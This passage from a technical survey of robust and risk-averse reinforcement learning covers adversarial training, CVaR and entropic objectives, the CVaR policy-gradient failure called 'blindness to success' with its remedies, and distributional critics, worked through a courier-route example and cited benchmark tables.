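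Training can also cycle without converging. If the players in the two-bridge courier example are updated in turn, the agent takes the east bridge, the adversary learns to close it, the agent switches to the west bridge, the adversary follows, and the agent switches back. Each update is sensible on its own, but the players never reach the solution, which is to choose between the bridges by coin toss. Neural networks change more gradually than this, but each player's learning still changes the environment for the other, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) identifies as a cause of instability. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that alternating updates carry no guarantee of convergence but perform well in practice. But Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhang and colleagues showing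 that RARL can be unstable even on linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard textbook case in control theory.

An agent trained against a single adversary may learn to beat only that adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) addresses this by training the agent against a population of adversaries.

Many algorithms train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates, because a single network tends to overestimate value. Wu and colleagues also report that under attack the two estimates can differ widely, and the lower one is then often far below the true value.

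### Restraining the adversary

The simplest way to restrain the adversary is to limit how often or how much it can interfere. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes two versions, one in which the adversary occasionally chooses the action and one in which it perturbs every action slightly. The first resembles a fault in which a controller sometimes receives a wrong command, and the second resembles a motor that is always a little off.

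*Bounded Rationality Curricula* rewards both players for keeping some randomness in their actions, which makes the game easier to solve. It also lets the adversary become more effective as training goes on. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also makes the environment harder in stages, and updates the agent to anticipate the adversary's response. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) adds noise to the updates, so that training samples many policies instead of settling on one. According to the paper, this worked on an inverted pendulum where earlier methods had failed.

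Wu and colleagues change what the adversary gains from an attack. Its reward becomes

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the agent's reward and R(s) measures how close state s is to failure, for example how far the torso has sunk below a safe height. The adversary therefore loses reward when the agent is already about to fall, and it learns to attack mostly when the agent can still recover. On the walker, this gave much higher returns than an adversary that ignored the danger. Making the adversary attack harder in dangerous states severely destabilised training.

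They also penalised disagreement between the two value networks. To test the complete method, they froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. The agents' returns, with standard deviations over five training runs, were:

| Task | RARL | Bounded-rationality curriculum | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
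| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cart and pole | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

The new method has the highest average every time, but five runs with spreads this wide are weak evidence, especially on the hopper. The comparison also does not show how much any of these methods improves on ordinary training, because Wu and colleagues tested the ordinary agent without an adversary.

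### Between the average and the worst case

Rigter's objection that the robust approach can be too cautious is an objection to taking the minimum over 𝒫. One answer, which Derman and colleagues called soft-robust in 2018, is to replace the minimum with an average weighted by how plausible each model is. For the courier, with all values of p from 0 to 0.2 equally likely, this brings route B back to −28, which removes all of the caution and not just the excess. The averaging is more useful when it changes the best action. In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues reported that both soft-robust and worst-case agents beat ordinary ones on simulated robots with perturbed dynamics.

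EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, lies between the two. It draws many simulators as in domain randomization, runs an episode in each, keeps only the worst fraction ε of the episodes and updates the policy on those. If we rank the courier's simulators by their average return, the worst fraction ε has an average jam probability of 0.2 − 0.1ε, and route B scores

−20 − 80 × (0.2 − 0.1ε) = −36 + 8ε.

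At ε = 1 this score equals the soft-robust value of −28, and as ε shrinks it approaches the worst-case value of −36. The agent takes the bridge if ε is above 0.75. In practice, one episode per simulator isn't enough to determine that simulator's average, so the worst episodes include bad luck as well as bad models. At ε = 0.5, the worst half of the trips contains every jam, and route B scores −36 instead of −32. EPOpt is therefore somewhat more cautious about chance than a method that ranks the models.

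Pan and colleagues (2019) kept the adversary but gave the two players opposite attitudes to risk. Disasters are rare, so an agent that meets only random disturbances has few chances to learn from them. The risk-seeking adversary seeks out disasters, while the risk-averse agent avoids actions whose value is uncertain. Wu and colleagues explain that the method measures risk by the disagreement among several value networks. This disagreement reflects ignorance more than chance, so after enough training the networks could agree perfectly about the value of an action that ends in a crash one time in ten.

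A designer can also remove implausible models from the set itself. Grand-Clément describes the usual construction, which starts from estimated transition probabilities and allows every model within some distance of them. The choice of distance matters a good deal. Under the ℓ₁ distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, a limit of 0.1 lets the adversary move 5% of the probability anywhere. It could invent 100-minute jams in the back streets, where none has ever occurred, and lower route A's average to

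0.95 × (−30) + 0.05 × (−100) = −33.5.

A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the estimate rules this out, because the divergence is infinite if the new model gives any probability to an event that has zero probability under the estimate. The limit helps only if such events really are impossible. An estimate based on observed frequencies from ten clear trips over the bridge would wrongly give zero probability to a trip that is not clear.

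Another kind of set, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states can deviate from their nominal probabilities. On route C, with a limit of one deviation, the set again reflects the designer's knowledge that only one bridge has roadworks, so the agent can go back to taking the bridges.

### Bad episodes from a diffusion model

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate difficult but plausible episodes. The model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an episode remains. Because it produces the whole episode at once, its errors do not build up as they do in a model that predicts one time step after another.

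In each denoising step, the method shifts the average μ of the next, less noisy version to

μ − cΣg,

where g is the gradient of the predicted return and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Moving against the gradient makes the episode worse for the agent. The size of the shift is

c = √(2 log η / gᵀΣg), with η = (1/α)^(1/N),

which is meant to keep any episode from becoming more than 1/α times as likely as before, the same limit under which a bounded adversary is equivalent to CVaR. With α = 0.1 and 100 steps, η is only about 1.02, so the guidance consists of many very small nudges. The agent trains on the resulting episodes, then collects new data in the ordinary simulator, which serves to update the diffusion model, and the cycle repeats.

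Foffano and colleagues trained each method for 1.5 million steps and measured nominal performance on five simulated tasks (higher is better, including for the negative scores):

| Method | Hopper | Cheetah | Walker | Reaching arm | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diffusion | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −3.97 | 1,000 |
| Diffusion without the adversary | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.48 | 1,000 |
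| Ordinary training (PPO) | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.17 | 1,000 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.80 | 1,000 |
| Worst case over a set (M2TD3) | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.28 | 635 |

The bottom row only partly supports the criticism that the worst-case method is too cautious. The method earned about an eighth of the ordinary agent's return on the hopper and also did badly on the arm and the pendulum, but it beat the ordinary agent on the other two tasks. It also uses a different learning algorithm, and a low score can come from failed training as easily as from caution.

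The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, since the adversarial method is built on the other one. Adding the adversary lowered performance by about 2% on the hopper and raised it by about 25% on the walker, while the difference on the cheetah is well within the margin of error. So this form of adversarial training did not clearly reduce nominal performance. It also did better than the alternatives in most tests that changed masses, friction or gravity. Its performance still dropped under some extreme changes, and Foffano and colleagues suspect this is because the generated episodes remain plausible under the training physics. If so, the restriction to plausible episodes, which keeps the agent from being too cautious, also leaves it unprepared for very different conditions.

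### Training on whole sets of inputs

An agent that withstands every attack used in training may still fail against a new one. Wendl, Koller and colleagues address this problem for perturbed inputs, such as slightly wrong sensor readings, in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They pass the whole set of possible inputs through the policy network at once, rather than trying individual perturbations, and compute a set that encloses every possible output.

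Suppose a controller multiplies a sensor reading by 3. If the true reading is 1 and the sensor can be off by 0.1, the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the output between 2.7 and 3.3. Training penalises the width of the output set, here 0.6, which pushes the multiplier down. A multiplier of zero would make the width zero, but the output would no longer depend on the sensor, so training has to balance the penalty against task performance. Wendl and colleagues do this by giving each output in the set its own gradient.

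Small output sets make it easier to prove that no perturbation up to a given size can lead to an unsafe state. Wendl and colleagues report such proofs for input perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning, as well as better certified worst-case performance. Because the baseline is standard training, the factor of nine does not measure how much the method improves on adversarial training.

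## Replacing the average return with a measure of risk

Varying the simulator and adding an adversary both change the training environment. The alternative is to replace the average return with a measure that gives bad returns more weight. Several such measures are in use. Which gambles are worth taking depends on the measure, and some measures are much harder to train with than others.

### Variance, exponentials and weighted quantiles

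The simplest option subtracts a penalty for spread from the average:

E[G] − λ Var[G], with λ above 0.

Route B has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 80² = 576, so the courier's agent switches to route A once λ exceeds 2/576, or about 0.0035. But penalising variance also penalises returns that are better than average. Suppose route D normally takes 30 minutes, like route A, but on one day in ten the roads are empty and it takes 10. Route D is never slower than A, yet with λ = 0.1 the agent rejects it, because its average of −28 and variance of 36 give it a score of −31.6.

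Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Return Capping* that penalising variance can cause problems in decision making because the resulting measure is not coherent. A coherent measure satisfies a few consistency conditions, including that an option that is never worse must not score lower. They make the same criticism of value at risk, which is the α-quantile of the return. For route B at α = 0.2, the quantile is −20, and it would still be −20 if a jam lasted a week. Luo and Delage (2026) therefore argue in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that maximising a single quantile may not prevent catastrophes.

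The exponential or entropic objective is

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

The agent is risk-averse when β is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive. Noorani and colleagues show that for small β the objective is close to E[G] + (β/2) Var[G], so a small negative β acts as a variance penalty. Further from zero, the objective behaves better than a variance penalty, and it never ranks route D below route A. Route B is worth about −29.6 at β = −0.005 and −31.6 at β = −0.01, and the agent switches from B to A at about β = −0.0061. As β falls further, B's value approaches its worst-case return of −100.

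A suitable β depends on the units of the reward, which is inconvenient in practice. If the designer measured the courier's trips in seconds and kept β = −0.01, route B would be worth about −5,770 seconds, or −96 minutes, which is close to its worst case.

CVaR avoids this problem because α is a fraction of episodes. But it is unaffected by anything above the α-quantile. At α = 0.5, routes A and D have the same CVaR, because the worst half of the trips on either takes 30 minutes.

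Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, let the designer weight the whole distribution. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) gives the general form as

∫ q(u) φ(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where q(u) is again the return that marks off the worst fraction u of episodes. The weights φ(u) must be non-negative, must integrate to 1 and must never increase with u, so a better outcome cannot count for more than a worse one. Setting φ = 1 everywhere gives the average. Setting φ = 1/α up to α and zero beyond it gives CVaR. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), every spectral measure is also a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels. A common choice mixes the average with one CVaR, which restores some interest in the better outcomes.

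| Objective | Route A | Route B | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −30 | −28 | −28 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | −30 | −85.6 | −31.6 |
| Entropic, β = −0.005 | −30 | −29.6 | −28.1 |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | −30 | −31.6 | −28.2 |
| Entropic, β = +0.01 | −30 | −25.7 | −27.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | −30 | −36 | −30 |
| Half average, half CVaR at α = 0.5 | −30 | −32 | −29 |

Risk-seeking objectives suit tasks where only the best of many attempts counts, as in some language-model training. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) mentions a 2019 objective by Petersen and colleagues that updates the policy only on episodes whose return exceeds a chosen quantile.

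### The CVaR policy gradient

Most of the work on training with CVaR uses policy gradients. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually a neural network, and each update moves θ in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For the average return, this direction is

∇E[G] = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Each ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in θ that would make action a more likely in state s, so actions from episodes with high returns become more likely. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out, which means that the agent doesn't need to know them.

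To get the corresponding formula for CVaR, it helps to write CVaR as a maximum:

CVaR at level α = max over y: y − (1/α) E[(y − G)⁺],

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best y is the α-quantile q. For route B at α = 0.5, q is −20 and the formula gives −20 − 2 × 0.1 × 80 = −36, the same as before. When θ changes, q changes too, but y was already at its best value, so to first order this makes no difference. Only the expectation matters, and putting −(q − G)⁺ in place of the return in the ordinary policy gradient gives

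∇CVaR = (1/α) E[1{G ≤ q} × (G − q) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where 1{G ≤ q} equals 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for the rest. In practice the program runs a batch of N episodes, takes q from the batch itself and averages. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor introduced this method in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014).

The factor 1{G ≤ q} makes the method need many episodes. At α = 0.05, only the 5 worst episodes in a batch of 100 can contribute, so the agent has to run 2,000 episodes to get 100 bad ones to learn from. The best of the five usually sets q, so its weight is zero.

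The factor G − q is never positive, so the update can only lower the probability of actions from bad episodes. It does not directly reinforce actions that worked.

### Blindness to success

Discarding the good episodes can also stop learning. Suppose the courier's agent trains at α = 0.05 and currently takes the bridge on 95% of its trips. It meets a jam on 9.5% of all trips, so the five worst episodes in a batch of 100 are nearly always jams. When they are, all five return −100, so q is −100, every weight G − q is zero and the policy does not change. The agent should learn from the batch's trips through the back streets, about five of them, which return −30, but the program has discarded them. The policy changes only when a batch contains fewer than five jams, which happens about once in thirty batches.

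Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success". They prove that if a fraction b of the returns share the lowest value, and b is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(b − α)²).

With b = 0.25, α = 0.05 and batches of 400 episodes, this bound is below one in ten million even after a million updates. For the courier, b − α is only 0.045, so the bound is too weak to be useful. This is consistent with an occasional lucky batch getting the agent moving.

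Their main test is a maze with a guarded shortcut. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses a point per step, up to 32. In one episode out of five, a guard stands in the shortcut and takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The shortcut has the better average return, while the long way round has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. During training with the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long way in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes fell into the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes were those in which the agent wandered about and reached neither the guard nor the target. Because these episodes all had a return of −32, the gradient was zero, and the agent never learned to prefer the long way.

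By the theorem, bigger batches make an escape less likely. Starting from a policy trained on the average return doesn't help either, because that policy has already learned to take the shortcut.

### Tightening α and sampling harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first is to start risk-neutral and tighten α gradually. At update m of M, training uses

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m/(0.8M)),

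which falls in a straight line from 1 to α over the first 80% of training. Early on, good episodes count almost as they do in ordinary training, so the agent learns to reach the target.

In the second remedy, the program learns which simulator settings produce the worst returns, draws those more often, and reweights the episodes to correct for it. For instance, a designer could raise the courier's jam probability from 0.1 to 0.5 during training, and multiply the weight of each jammed trip by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and of each clear trip by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The objective stays the same, but each batch contains five times as many jams. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most a fraction α of its usual value. That would make up for the discarded episodes, but real samplers achieve only part of this reduction.

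In the maze, the agent learned the long way round only when training combined the gradual tightening with the harder conditions. With the gradual tightening alone, it learned the shortcut and stayed with it, and with the harder conditions alone, it still did not learn from its successes.

The combined method also did well in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The leading car brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. The target was α = 0.01, so the standard gradient uses only four episodes from a batch of 400. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR gradient did worse on CVaR than ordinary training, even though it was meant to improve CVaR.

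In a third task, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, with rare surges in demand. An agent trained the ordinary way kept four servers running by default and coped badly with surges. One trained with the standard CVaR gradient kept eight running at all times. One trained with the combined method kept five and added more when a surge came, and it achieved a better CVaR and lost less average return than the agent trained with the standard gradient. The combined method's main drawback is that the designer must be able to control at least some of the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

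### Capping good returns

Mead and colleagues keep every episode and cap the good ones. The agent maximises

E[min(G, C)],

where C is a fixed cap. Since min(G, C) = C − (C − G)⁺, this is the expression inside the maximum for CVaR with y fixed at C, apart from constants. If C equals the α-quantile of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR.

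For the courier at α = 0.5, the best policy takes route A, and its quantile is −30. With a cap of −30, a clear trip over the bridge counts as −30 and a jam still counts as −100, so route B averages −37 and the agent takes route A. With any cap above about −22, the agent takes route B and is no longer risk-averse. With a cap of −100, every trip counts as −100, so the agent can't distinguish between the routes.

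Nobody knows the right cap before training, so the program estimates it from recent batches and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. The program also spreads the capped return over the steps of the episode, so the agent can learn which actions contributed to it. The agent observes its running total of rewards because the action with the best CVaR can depend on that total.

Mead and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the guarded maze, in which the penalty for each step continues for up to 161 steps. All six training runs with capping found the safe route. With PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, restricted to the worst episodes, two of six runs found it, one settled on the shortcut and three never reached the target. None of the six runs with the standard CVaR gradient reached the target. In a simpler grid version of the maze, the restricted PPO found the safe route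 every time but needed about twice as many steps as capping. On a road-navigation task, the two methods performed about equally, except that two of the eight PPO runs failed.

The minimum cap mattered a good deal. In both mazes, setting it at the theoretically correct value made the agent settle on the shortcut, because it stopped exploring before it found the safe route, which is about twice as long. A much lower minimum worked in the mazes. In a lunar-landing task, a low minimum was unreliable, and the team had to set it from the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

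### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

An agent often needs to be careful only in a few places. A driver on an empty road can behave like anyone else. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, use this observation to write the policy as

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s),

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one and w(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. All episodes help to train πⁿ, and CVaR gradients train the rest. In their maze, w was high only near the start, where the safe route and the shortcut part. After that point the risk-neutral actions are mostly right anyway.

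The mixture also learned to avoid risky regions with two simulated robots, a cheetah and an ant, whereas the standard CVaR gradient left the robot close to its starting point. But the mixture depends on the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies agreeing nearly everywhere. When Mead and colleagues changed the lunar-landing task so that the risky side gave 70 more points on average, the two policies conflicted directly, and the mixture converged to the risk-neutral one.

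### The remedies compared

Luo and Delage provide the most recent comparison of these methods and propose a new one. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so they use a network that predicts quantiles of the return to add a second estimate of that average to the objective. Both parts of the objective have the same value, but every episode contributes to the gradient of the second.

Luo and Delage ran each method ten times on three tasks. In the maze, the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn, as in the earlier studies. Return capping reached high returns but did not find the safe route in every run, even though they gave it the correct cap. A method by Kim and Min that weights rewards by the predicted chance of ending in the tail made early progress and then failed. On the lunar lander, only the new method landed on the safe side nearly every time. On the inverted pendulum, return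 capping often entered the noisy region, while the standard CVaR gradient avoided it but learned slowly.

The comparison used batches of only 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 the standard gradient was computed from two episodes per batch. Mead and colleagues got much better results with return capping in mazes, using a different learning algorithm and more data per update. Luo and Delage also concede that they have no proof that their quantile updates converge to the right policy from an arbitrary starting point.

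These benchmarks are also artificial because, in most of them, the designers added noise to one region of a familiar task to check whether the agent avoids it. Luo and Delage left out the cheetah and the ant because an agent in those tasks can earn high returns by wandering near its starting point, which makes it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would be. The results are fairly good evidence that the standard gradient is unreliable at small α, but weaker evidence about which remedy to choose for a new task.

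### Why risk aversion buys robustness

The equivalence that Chow and colleagues proved between CVaR and a limited adversary is easiest to see from the adversary's side. The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ of its choice, and solves

minimise over ξ: E[ξG], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The second condition keeps the total probability at 1. To lower the average as much as possible, the adversary sets ξ to its limit on the worst outcomes and takes the probability away from the best ones. The worst fraction α then has all the probability, since α × (1/α) = 1, so the resulting average is the average over that fraction, which is the CVaR. For route B at α = 0.5, the adversary doubles the jam probability, which gives the same −36 as before.

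An agent that maximises CVaR therefore maximises its average return under the worst of these shifts, without anyone having to simulate them. A designer who fears that the jam probability could reach 0.3 needs an α of one third or less.

The guarantee does not cover events that were impossible in training, such as a 200-minute jam. Foffano and colleagues note that the adversary's budget covers the whole trajectory, so small shifts that repeat at every step can also break the limit. Suppose an episode has twenty deliveries and the probability of a jam on each rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Any sequence with four or more jams becomes more than twice as likely, and a sequence of twenty jams about a million times as likely. CVaR at α = 0.5 gives no guarantee against this shift over the whole episode, although it does for a single trip.

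The entropic objective has a similar interpretation, in which the adversary pays for its changes instead of facing a fixed limit. For β below 0, Noorani and colleagues show that the objective equals

minimum over ρ̂: E[G under ρ̂] + (1/|β|) × KL(ρ̂, ρ),

where ρ is the distribution of episodes in training, ρ̂ is the adversary's version and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For route B at β = −0.01, the adversary's best choice is a jam probability of about 0.198. This lowers the average to −35.9 and costs the adversary 4.3, which gives the value of −31.6 found earlier.

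The average in a changed environment is therefore never lower than the entropic value minus KL/|β|. If jams rise to three in ten, the bound for route B is −46.9 and the true average is −44, so the bound can be fairly tight. But it is minus infinity if the new environment produces anything that was impossible in training.

### The cart-pole experiment

Noorani and colleagues tested the exponential objective on the cart-pole task described earlier, in which the pole's length changes after training. They dropped the logarithm, which does not change the best policy, and used an update that weights each action by

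(1/β) exp(βR),

where R is the reward still to come in the episode. The agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up. With β = −0.1, and ignoring discounting, an action taken 10 steps before the end of the episode gets a weight of about −3.7, and one taken 100 steps before the end gets about −0.0005. Unlike the CVaR gradient, this update discards no episodes, but it learns mostly from what happened just before the end.

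They trained each agent for 2,000 episodes, tested it for 1,000 and repeated everything with ten random seeds. At the training length, the risk-neutral agent, the risk-averse one (β = −0.1) and the risk-seeking one (β = +0.1) had similar average returns and similar CVaRs. At other lengths, the risk-neutral agent's CVaR at α = 0.1 fell quickly, while the other two agents stayed stable over a wider range, especially the risk-averse one. Risk aversion therefore improved robustness here with no clear loss of nominal performance.

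A second set of agents used an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The risk-averse version was again much more robust to changes in pole length. The risk-neutral version needed 5,000 episodes instead of 2,000 to reach similar performance in training. On a double-pendulum swing-up task, the risk-averse actor-critic agent was more robust only to small changes in length.

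The duality probably doesn't explain these results. In the standard cart-pole simulator, the policy is the only source of randomness after the start. A pole of a different length therefore follows paths that were impossible in training, so the divergence is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. The risk-seeking agents also gained some robustness, which the theory does not predict. Some of the benefit may come from easier learning, since Noorani and colleagues find that the exponential update makes training faster and less noisy. They also chose the learning rates by looking at the learning curves, and their networks had only 16 hidden units.

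### Limits on cost

A designer who cannot decide how much risk aversion to build into the objective can use a safety constraint instead:

maximise E[G], subject to E[K] ≤ d,

where K is the cost of an episode and d is the limit. A common method turns this into the single objective E[G] − λ(E[K] − d), raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose the courier may deliver at most 5% of parcels more than an hour late. Route B is late 10% of the time, so the best policy uses each route for half of the trips and averages −29. The method settles at λ = 20, a penalty of 20 minutes for each late parcel, which makes both routes score the same. This penalty follows from a limit with a clear meaning, unlike one tuned by hand.

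A limit on the average still permits a few terrible episodes. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) limits the CVaR, with finance and energy markets as intended applications. Its algorithms use policy gradients for both the objective and the constraint, and they converge to a locally optimal policy. Because few examples fall in the tail, Prashanth samples bad outcomes more often and reweights them to correct for the oversampling, as Greenberg and colleagues do.

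## Learning the whole distribution of returns

The CVaR policy gradient estimates the worst returns from scratch in each batch and discards most of the episodes. Distributional reinforcement learning instead stores this information in the critic, the network that predicts the return still to come. The critic learns to predict the whole distribution of returns rather than only the average, and it learns from both good and bad episodes.

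### From one average to many quantiles

The starting point is a version of the Bellman equation without the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives it as

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′),

where Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, R is the next reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The sign =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. Taking the average of both sides gives back the ordinary equation.

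Suppose the bridge on route B is 5 minutes from the depot. From the bridge, the remaining return is −15 with probability 0.9 and −95 with probability 0.1. Adding the −5 for the first stretch to each return gives the distribution for the whole trip, which is −20 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1.

A network needs some finite way to describe a distribution. C51, the algorithm with which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos launched the current line of work in 2017, uses a fixed row of possible returns and learns their probabilities. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turned this around. Their critic outputs N values, each with probability 1/N, and learns where the values should lie. The i-th value estimates the quantile at level

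τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N),

so ten values estimate the quantiles at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For route B, the lowest should be −100 and the other nine −20, which gives the correct average of −28. This design doesn't require the designer to know the range of returns in advance, as C51 does.

A critic with too few values can miss a rare event completely. With four values, the lowest level is 0.125, which is above the jam probability, so all four settle at −20 and the critic predicts no jams. Dabney and colleagues used 200 values in their main experiments.

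### One update by hand

The critic learns each value by quantile regression. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss is

τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

At τ = 0.05, a minute of error costs 19 times as much when the estimate is too high as when it is too low. The estimate therefore sinks until only 5% of the targets lie below it. At high quantiles the weights are the other way round, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) explains. The resulting update for each value θᵢ is

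θᵢ ← θᵢ + η(τᵢ − 1{r + γz′ < θᵢ}),

where η is the step size, z′ is a value drawn from the prediction for the next state, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all ten values for route B start at −60, the critic already has the right distribution at the bridge, and η = 2. The target is then −20 or −100, and one update gives:

| Value | After drawing −20 | After drawing −100 | Average change |
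|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (τ = 0.05) | −59.9 | −61.9 | −0.1 |
| Second lowest (τ = 0.15) | −59.7 | −61.7 | +0.1 |
| Highest (τ = 0.95) | −58.1 | −60.1 | +1.7 |

At these rates, the highest value reaches −20 after about 24 updates, while the lowest needs about 400 to reach −100, so the critic learns the typical trip long before it learns how bad a jam is.

Practical versions compare each estimate with every value predicted for the next state, which makes the update less noisy than comparing it with just one. Dabney and colleagues also smooth the loss near zero error. They prove that, for a fixed policy, repeating the Bellman update followed by the reduction to N quantiles converges to a single answer.

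### Reading caution off the critic

The CVaR at level α is the average of the lowest αN values. With ten values and α = 0.5, route B's lowest five are one −100 and four −20s, which average −36 as before. The same critic also gives the CVaR at other levels, so a courier agent could use one critic to choose the bridge for ordinary parcels and the back streets for urgent ones.

The robot studies below rely mostly on the Wang measure, which comes from insurance pricing. It gives the worst fraction τ of outcomes a total weight of

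Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At β = 0 the result is the ordinary average, a positive β moves weight to bad outcomes and a negative β moves it to good ones. Route B is worth about −51 at β = 1 and −21 at β = −1. Unlike CVaR, the measure gives every outcome some weight.

Reusing a critic in this way is exact only when no further decisions follow. Otherwise, the critic's quantiles describe the returns of the policy that produced its training data, and a more cautious agent would also act differently in later steps. Choosing the action with the highest CVaR at each step also may not maximise the CVaR of the whole episode.

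An agent can also use the risk measure to weight its policy updates. PPO-style methods reinforce an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better things went than the critic predicted. The basic ingredient is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and the risk-aware version computes both V terms from the reweighted quantiles. Suppose the courier's agent nearly always takes the back streets, so the depot is worth about −30, and this time it turns towards the bridge. With plain averages, the new state is worth −28, δ is +2, and the turn becomes more likely. With CVaR at α = 0.5, the new state is worth −36, δ is −6, and the turn becomes less likely.

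### Higher averages for risk-neutral agents

Control over risk is one claimed benefit. The other is that an agent collects a higher average return when its critic learns the distribution, even if the agent then acts only on the mean. The early evidence came from 57 Atari video games. Dabney and colleagues compared their algorithm, QR-DQN, with others built on DQN, the deep Q-learning algorithm that had mastered many of these games in 2015. After 200 million frames, the scores as percentages of a human player's were:

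| Algorithm | Mean | Median | Games with a higher score than DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | – |
| Best variant with an ordinary critic | 592% | 172% | 44 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 50 |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% | 54 |

These scores are each agent's best at any point in training, so they overstate how well all the agents perform. QR-DQN also used a different optimiser from DQN, so learning the distribution may not explain the whole gap. But an improvement on 54 of 57 games is hard to dismiss, especially as C51 had already shown a similar one.

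It is less obvious why predicting the spread should help an agent that ignores it. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) trained pairs of agents on identical experience, one with an ordinary critic and one with a distributional critic. They proved that if the critics store a separate entry for each state and action, the mean of the predicted distribution equals the ordinary agent's estimate after every update, so the two agents choose the same actions. The same holds for some linear critics. The proofs assume that the distributional critic learns probabilities for fixed returns, as C51 does. They don't cover quantile critics, which can distort the mean, as the four-value example shows.

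Their experiments broadly agreed with the theorem. In a 12-by-12 grid, a distributional agent that met the theorem's conditions performed identically to an ordinary one. With linear critics on cart-pole and a two-link pendulum, the ordinary agent learned faster and performed better when there were few input features. When a two-layer neural network replaced the fixed features, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both reached the same final performance. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the early layers of deep networks and from the way C51 produces probabilities. If so, learning the distribution helps train the network rather than helping the agent make decisions.

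*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) studies environments where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Loon's balloons flew in such an environment, and their controller used QR-DQN. The paper proves that the distribution of returns can change smoothly with the state even where individual trajectories diverge. The proof requires some randomness in the transitions, and the advantage of learning the distribution disappears in a fully observed deterministic system. With that randomness, the average return is just as smooth as the distribution, so the paper claims that learning the distribution makes training steadier, not that the distribution is an easier function to learn.

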